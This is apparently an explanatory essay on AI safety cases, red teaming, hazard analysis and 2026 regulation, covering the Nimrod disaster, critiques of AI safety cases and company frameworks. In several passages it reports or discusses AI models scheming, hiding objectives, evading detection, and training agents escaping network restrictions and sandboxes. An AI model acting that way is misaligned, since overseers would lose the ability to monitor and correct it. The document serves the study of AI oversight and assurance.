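For some harms, this much structure may not be worth the effort. Suppose the calendar agent gives the wrong time in about ten emails a month, and each mistake wastes ten minutes. The firm loses less than two hours a month. A hazard analysis that took 50 hours, like the one for the programme that selected training material, would take about two and a half years to save that much time, even if it prevented every mistake. A test of 600 realistic requests takes less work and, if it finds no errors, gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the error rate. Users would probably report most later mistakes.

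Safety engineers have some sympathy with this view. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the Nimrod disaster, criticised military safety cases for costing too much for the risks they covered and for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. When a harm is frequent, mild and easy to see, a firm may well learn nothing from a formal analysis that it would not learn from a good test.

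But the argument for testing alone holds only if somebody has already established that the harm is mild. That is a conclusion about hazards, and it depends on the setting. In a hospital, the same wrong time could make a patient miss an operation. The tests must also resemble real use, and OpenAI applies this to both the length and variety of the tasks.

The case for testing also assumes that mistakes happen one at a time. If the agent mishandles the change from summer to winter time, every meeting could be an hour off on the same morning, and 600 tests in July would miss it. Even the case for testing therefore needs a short list of what could go wrong and a statement of who will use the system and for what. An afternoon's discussion may be enough to produce both.

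### Is there evidence that safety cases work?

There is surprisingly little evidence for the value of safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research and judged the evidence to be poor. The main study of the method's effectiveness relied on earlier publications and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Reports from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

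All three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they have no obvious reason to disparage it. They want studies that compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, such as following detailed technical standards. These are hard to do because companies seldom share their safety cases and are unlikely to pay to assure one system twice. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, so the lack of it for safety cases does not show that they fail.

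One serious objection to safety cases is that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may be prone to confirmation bias. Leveson raised this objection and has suggested that safety cases may do harm even apart from their cost.

### Do AI developers use the method properly?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observed that it was still unclear what a safety case would look like for the most advanced AI models. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) offered a framework with four categories of argument, the first being that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Much of the later work built on theirs.

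In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, argued that this work had used the method's name but left out much of its content. In their account, developers typically argue in an AI safety case that a model is safe to deploy because they tested it and found no problem. This is the same argument as in the calendar agent's first case, though the diagram is more elaborate. Under established practice, a safety case would also cover what the developer did earlier, such as whether it removed dangerous material from the training data.

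They also object to making a separate safety case for each stage of development, since decisions made in training affect what can go wrong in use. They criticise the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture apply only to less capable systems, because a careful organisation matters even more when a model is powerful and poorly understood.

Another objection concerns what counts as a hazard. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold. In ordinary hazard analysis, analysts would list the wrong goal as a hazard from the start and rate its severity separately.

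These are good reasons to distrust a case that begins with the finished model, but they don't show that any particular AI safety case reached a false conclusion. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues chose to focus on deployment decisions and said others could adapt the framework to training. Feakins and colleagues' example covers two dangers, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. Its evidence comes from general research rather than from one system, so it shows how to lay out a case but not that anyone could complete one. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of engineering's quantitative methods to struggle with AI.

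Practice may be moving toward safety cases. In November 2026 OpenAI said it had introduced them and that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before release.

### Greenblatt's doubt

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who later studied the Hugging Face agents, doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases where they matter most. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (Greenblatt, 2025) discusses cases that a company's AI work is very unlikely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Greenblatt suggests that such a case should put the total risk over the company's lifetime at no more than 0.25%. He gives companies less than a 20% chance of making one if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms the best human experts.

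One reason is that a company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, which Greenblatt thinks no AI company is likely to achieve in that time. Another is that a model might be scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. He gives about a 15% chance that all the evidence on this will look favourable, and even then he might lower his probability of scheming only to about 3%. To get from there to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence or controls that cut the odds about thirteenfold. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that controls cannot deliver even a tenfold cut at a cost a competitive company could bear.

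Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without a convincing case, because waiting for one could take many years and destroy their market position. He would often want a more responsible company to go ahead, so that it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. He prefers risk analysis, in which researchers estimate the risk, however large it is. He values a test more if a bad result would persuade people of the danger than if the test could only fill a gap in a safety case.

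The percentages are one researcher's judgement from January 2025, and they concern the most extreme risks. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading company will sometimes delay its work for safety, but the completed pauses lasted only days or weeks, which fits Greenblatt's prediction that companies would accept short delays. His doubt matters little for a calendar agent, because the firm can decide not to release it. Risk analysis differs from a safety case mainly in that the analyst doesn't begin with the conclusion. It needs most of the same parts, including hazards, controls, evidence and recorded doubts.

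### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave gives more detail in his 2017 speech. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the case to the aircraft's manufacturer. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base took no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, and the case did not address the lack of fire suppression in the part of the aircraft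 where the fire began. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. Thirty years without such an accident was evidence about the old conditions, but by 2006 the aircraft were ageing and flying much more in war zones. The record also included repeated fuel leaks, near misses that people had come to treat as normal.

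The paperwork made matters worse by giving people false confidence. Haddon-Cave says the same of complicated diagrams, and has seen GSN charts several yards long. He also criticises auditors who check whether a safety case followed the procedure rather than whether its argument is right. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London had heard similar complaints. Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and the Review recommended that the ministry keep them.

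### Attacking the argument

The obvious remedy is independent challenge. Haddon-Cave cites an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, who says that a safety case needs one person skilled at building it and another skilled at criticising it, and that the critic is too often missing.

But the Nimrod case did have an outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An independent reviewer evidently also needs to know how people really operate the system and have enough authority to stop it. After the Review, the UK set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. Defence Equipment & Support, which buys equipment for the British armed forces, counts this among the Review's most significant outcomes.

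Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start from what could go wrong. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) shows that the government accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations but rejected this one. An author can still start from what could go wrong by claiming that particular risks are under control and listing those that still need work.

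A company could also have a red team attack the argument itself. The reviewers would assume that the top claim is false and look for a way all the evidence could still be true. For the calendar agent, they would ask how Bob could learn about the appointment even though every email was clean. Somebody who knows how shared calendars work might realize that the event description could reveal it, without touching the software. The company could also measure its reviewers' skill by deleting a known hazard from a copy of the safety case and counting how many of them notice. This is the same idea as giving testers a copy of the assistant with a weakness built in.

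Safety cases must also change as the evidence changes, which is difficult when a developer updates its model every few weeks. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, argues that red-team findings and other test results remain in separate reports that nobody can combine, and proposes a standard machine-readable record. Each record lists a safety property, the method used to measure it, the result, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact model or dataset tested. When the model changes, the old fingerprint no longer matches, and software can block the release until somebody repeats the test.

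This would prevent the common mistake of relying on tests of an earlier version. The rules for combining results are less convincing, and software would enforce them even if they were unsound. In one example, two models that vote on an answer have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and Zhao suggests 0.6 as a cautious score for the pair. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they never fail on the same case, it succeeds 40% of the time. In another example, a system counts as "truthful" if its data are certified and its search step finds enough of the relevant passages, but the model could still misreport them.

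For the calendar agent, such a record would flag the day the firm switched to a new calendar service. Someone would still have to ask whether the new service sends its own notices.

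## What do companies and regulators require in 2026?

A developer in a hurry to release a model might not write a full safety case unless a law or its own policy requires one. The rules in 2026 differ on whether a developer must red-team its model, analyse the risks in a structured way, or write an argument that combines the two. They also differ in force, since a developer can rewrite its own policy but must obey any law that covers it.

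### The law in Europe and California

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", which is similar to red teaming. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Article 55 does not prescribe a hazard-analysis method or specify which successful attacks should stop a release.

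These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds much of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that sign can use it to show compliance with Article 55, while others must show compliance another way. Signatories first identify systemic risks and describe how each could lead to harm. They then analyse each risk using sources including model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release. Finally, they decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria they set themselves, and they may proceed only if it is.

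The Code lists red teaming as an example of an evaluation method, along with benchmarks and uplift studies. Signatories must use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but they can choose the method, and the Code does not prescribe a particular hazard analysis such as STPA or HAZOP.

The Code's closest equivalent to a safety case is the report that signatories must write on each model. In it, they must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For the calendar agent, one such condition would be the firm switching to a new calendar service. The firm traced its leak to the claim the leak affected, but the Code doesn't require signatories to do this for each red-team finding.

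California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But much of the duty is to describe an approach. For instance, a developer must explain how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", but it can decide how much those third parties do. SB 53 does not specifically require red teaming or a particular hazard analysis.

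This gives developers an incentive to promise less. Suppose one developer promises an STPA and a month of expert red teaming before every release, while another promises a workshop. Both frameworks could be lawful, but only the first developer would break the law by skipping the STPA.

Illinois' Senate Bill 315 concerns independent audits. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed its framework, so the public would not have to take the company's word for it. An audit that checked only procedure would have the weakness that Haddon-Cave criticised in military safety cases.

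OpenAI wants California to update SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Neither proposal is binding yet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

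OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is a company policy with legal weight, because OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers severe harm, including any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It sorts the risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

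OpenAI says it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying these risks and developing threat models, but it does not name a hazard-analysis method. The sources it lists, such as internal research, independent experts and government agencies, resemble the workshops and discussions that Mylius found in developers' earlier frameworks.

Each category has up to three tiers of capability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline excludes AI search answers, but the tier therefore does not measure how much a new model adds to existing models.

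Before release, OpenAI runs evaluations that can be repeated at scale to see whether a model may have reached a new tier. Expert red teaming then counts as "additional evidence" for checking those results, along with expert advice and more expensive outside evaluations. The company makes the final decision through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, but the framework doesn't specify how a red-team finding changes that decision. If testers found a universal jailbreak a week before release, staff would have to judge how much it added to the remaining risk to decide whether OpenAI had to delay, and two careful people could disagree.

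Other parts of the framework are more cautious. OpenAI treats the ability that testers draw out of a model in one round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It also documents why the remaining risk is acceptable and when that reasoning might stop applying, as the EU Code requires. This documentation is the beginning of a safety case, but it need not show how each piece of evidence supports each claim.

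Loss of control is the hardest category to test. A second-tier model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", so it might pass ordinary evaluations, which makes them poorly suited to showing that a model is below this tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory. For harmful manipulation, it expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before release.

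OpenAI also keeps an older policy with a firmer decision rule. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a system with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development for a system with "Critical" capability. Because the rule depends on capability, a red-team finding matters if it shows that a model is more capable, or a safeguard weaker, than OpenAI thought. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it was looking to develop this policy further, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

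The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, relies on regular Risk Reports. In them, Anthropic explains how its threat models, its models' capabilities and its safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. The reports combine different kinds of evidence into an argument, but they are closer to the risk analysis that Greenblatt prefers than to a safety case, because Anthropic can report an uncomfortably high risk.

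Anthropic also plans to describe in its Risk Reports how it checks the data and rewards it uses in the later stages of training. It will review a representative sample for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. This would supply some of the evidence from earlier in development that Feakins and colleagues found missing from AI safety cases. However, Anthropic aims only to find conflicts that Claude itself can detect, so the review could miss those that Claude doesn't recognize.

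### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases in training

OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026, nine days after a model in training got around its network restrictions. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI doubts it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

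The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks, and not the use of a finished model by employees or the public.

Before such a training run, a team would submit a structured safety case to several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. This decision rule is more definite than any in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it applies to monitoring alerts, not red-team findings.

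OpenAI would have red teams attack the sandboxes, using partly trained versions of the models that will later run inside them. The teams would also attack every service a model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. The July agents escaped through a service of this kind. Red teams need a complete list of these services, and drawing it up is a task for hazard analysis. By November, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models continually trying to reach the live internet or contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

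The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises the guidelines and judges that OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of where developers are now if it carried them out in full. The summary includes containment, monitoring, dissents written before a run and a review of residual risk, but no named hazard-analysis method. thezvi doubts that following the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and worries about the reliance on lists. thezvi would also count any attempt at misconduct as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it, which is a good suggestion because a blocked attempt is a near miss.

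OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases, and the four outside evaluators it signed up in November are meant to complement them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan for one of the four, Apollo Research, which will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out;
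- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

This is a good example of red teaming as one part of an argument. A clean red-team result and a clean record in internal use are both much weaker evidence if models can hide their reasoning, so the claims are not independent. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

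The table compares the main documents.

| Document | Force | Red teaming | Structured risk analysis | Argument that joins them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding, with extra time for older models | Required, as "adversarial testing" | Risk assessment required, method open | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with Article 55 | One of several example methods | Required in set steps, method open | A justification that the risks are acceptable |
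| California's SB 53 | Binding | Not specifically required | Developers describe their own approach | Not required |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Company policy that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow | Additional evidence | Threat models and capability tiers, no named method | A documented justification |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Voluntary and still developing | Attacks on sandboxes and connected services | A review of residual risk | A safety case |

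### The "audit gap"

A developer that follows all these rules may still be unable to prove that its model has no hidden objectives or will not escape control. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments increasingly expect such evidence and that red teaming cannot supply it. Like nostalgebraist writing about Claude 4, they reason that a model hiding an objective would leave the same test record as a model without one.

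Seth and Sankarapu compiled a list of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. Thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened 17 of them after 2019. The other four are included for comparison: a 2019 OECD recommendation, a United Nations resolution, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and AI companies' voluntary frameworks. Seth and Sankarapu concentrate on seven of the 21, chosen to represent different regions and kinds of rule. The seven are not a random sample, so they can't show how common the problem is.

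For each document, Seth and Sankarapu compare the level of model access that the accepted evidence seems to assume with the level that independent evaluators can routinely get. The "audit gap" is the difference between the two. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send requests and read the replies. Higher levels add the developer's documents, then partial access to the model's internals, then full access.

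A document gets a green rating if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could provide it, and red if the necessary access is not yet in use at scale. None of the seven documents was entirely green. Article 55 was amber and SB 53 was red. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework, did best, with a mixture of green and amber, because it breaks many broad principles into claims that evaluators can test one at a time.

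Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests such as red teaming are enough to measure bias or show that a model has some capability. They object only when such tests are used to claim that a dangerous property is absent. That objection is strong, but their ratings are weaker evidence because they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also acknowledge that the ratings are partly a judgement about what evaluators should be able to obtain.

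In the paper's main table, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 assume the same kinds of access, yet one is amber and the other red. The difference seems to come from what it would take to verify SB 53's claims about catastrophic risk, not from the evidence that the law accepts. Seth and Sankarapu also write that California dropped SB 1047's civil penalties when it passed SB 53, although SB 53 also has civil penalties.

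A more fundamental objection is that neither Article 55 nor SB 53 explicitly requires a developer to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate this by distinguishing what satisfies the law from what an outsider could verify. A developer can therefore comply fully with a law and still have an audit gap, and the public may wrongly take that compliance as proof of safety.

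The ratings are also based on the access that evaluators had in 2024 and 2025, and some have gained more since. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give staff from METR "employee-like access", although its employees may not share details of model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI's new evaluators can see some partly trained models, source code and training data. Both agreements are voluntary, and evaluators of other companies' models may still only be able to send requests and read replies.

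Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers also supply evidence from inside the model. The evidence would come from an activation probe like those in OpenAI's monitoring, an experiment that disables components to see which ones matter, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat each analysis in a sealed computing environment to protect the developer's secrets. The pass marks would be fixed beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the analysis failed.

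Some evidence suggests this would help. In one study Seth and Sankarapu cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the full trial isn't yet practical for the largest models, and a developer could train a model to look good on these particular measures. They consider such false reassurance the strongest objection to their plan. If the trial fails, they want governments to narrow the claims developers must support.

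### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government institutes. It imposes no duties, but its main report recommends research on assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures.

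Several priorities address the weaknesses of red teaming. The contributors want evaluations that still work when a model recognises a test, secure access for independent evaluators, and uplift studies combined with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also want red teams to test groups of agents working together. Such tests would resemble the Hugging Face incident more closely than tests of single agents.

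A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Red teaming applies most directly to two of them, validated deployment and resilience to attack. Most of the others concern how people design and supervise agents, for example by limiting an agent's access to what it needs, recording its actions, and making sure it can be interrupted.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for these principles varies and that methods for groups of agents are still being researched. But they conclude that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

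### Should regulators prescribe a method?

A company can easily meet a general duty to assess risk with a poor assessment. One company can spend weeks going through every command in a control structure while another holds a two-hour meeting, and both can truthfully report using a structured process. If regulators prescribed a method, they could compare the results and see which steps a company had skipped. Careful companies would also be less likely to lose business to careless ones.

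Some people in the industry have made similar arguments. In September, OpenAI wrote that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. David Robinson, who formerly worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, wants AI companies to learn from experts in nuclear engineering and aviation. Hazard analysis is meant to catch problems before they appear, but Robinson thinks OpenAI tends to fix them only afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

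However, nobody has shown which method works best for AI, so a law that named STPA now might commit developers to the wrong tool for years. Seth and Sankarapu also warn that once regulators accept a convenient test as sufficient evidence, later rules tend to copy it, and companies have less reason to develop anything better.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass successive thresholds of capability. OpenAI wants the standards to "accommodate different technical approaches". Companies have an interest in this flexibility, but it is reasonable while the methods are immature. However, each company could end up using its own holistic judgement to decide what counts as "sufficient".

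Regulators could avoid much of this problem by specifying what developers must record instead of how they must analyse risks. A developer would list the losses and hazards it considered, explain its choice of method, and state which version and which attacks each red-team campaign covered. Before testing, it would also decide how each kind of finding would affect the release. Even if the calendar agent's owner used STPA and a chatbot developer used threat models, a reviewer could check both records for the same things.

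An independent reviewer would still have to challenge the content of such a record. For narrow and well-understood harms, regulators could go further and prescribe the tests, since even Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests adequate there. For severe harms, the most useful requirement is probably to set the decision rule in advance, because it is hard to judge a new jailbreak impartially a week before release.
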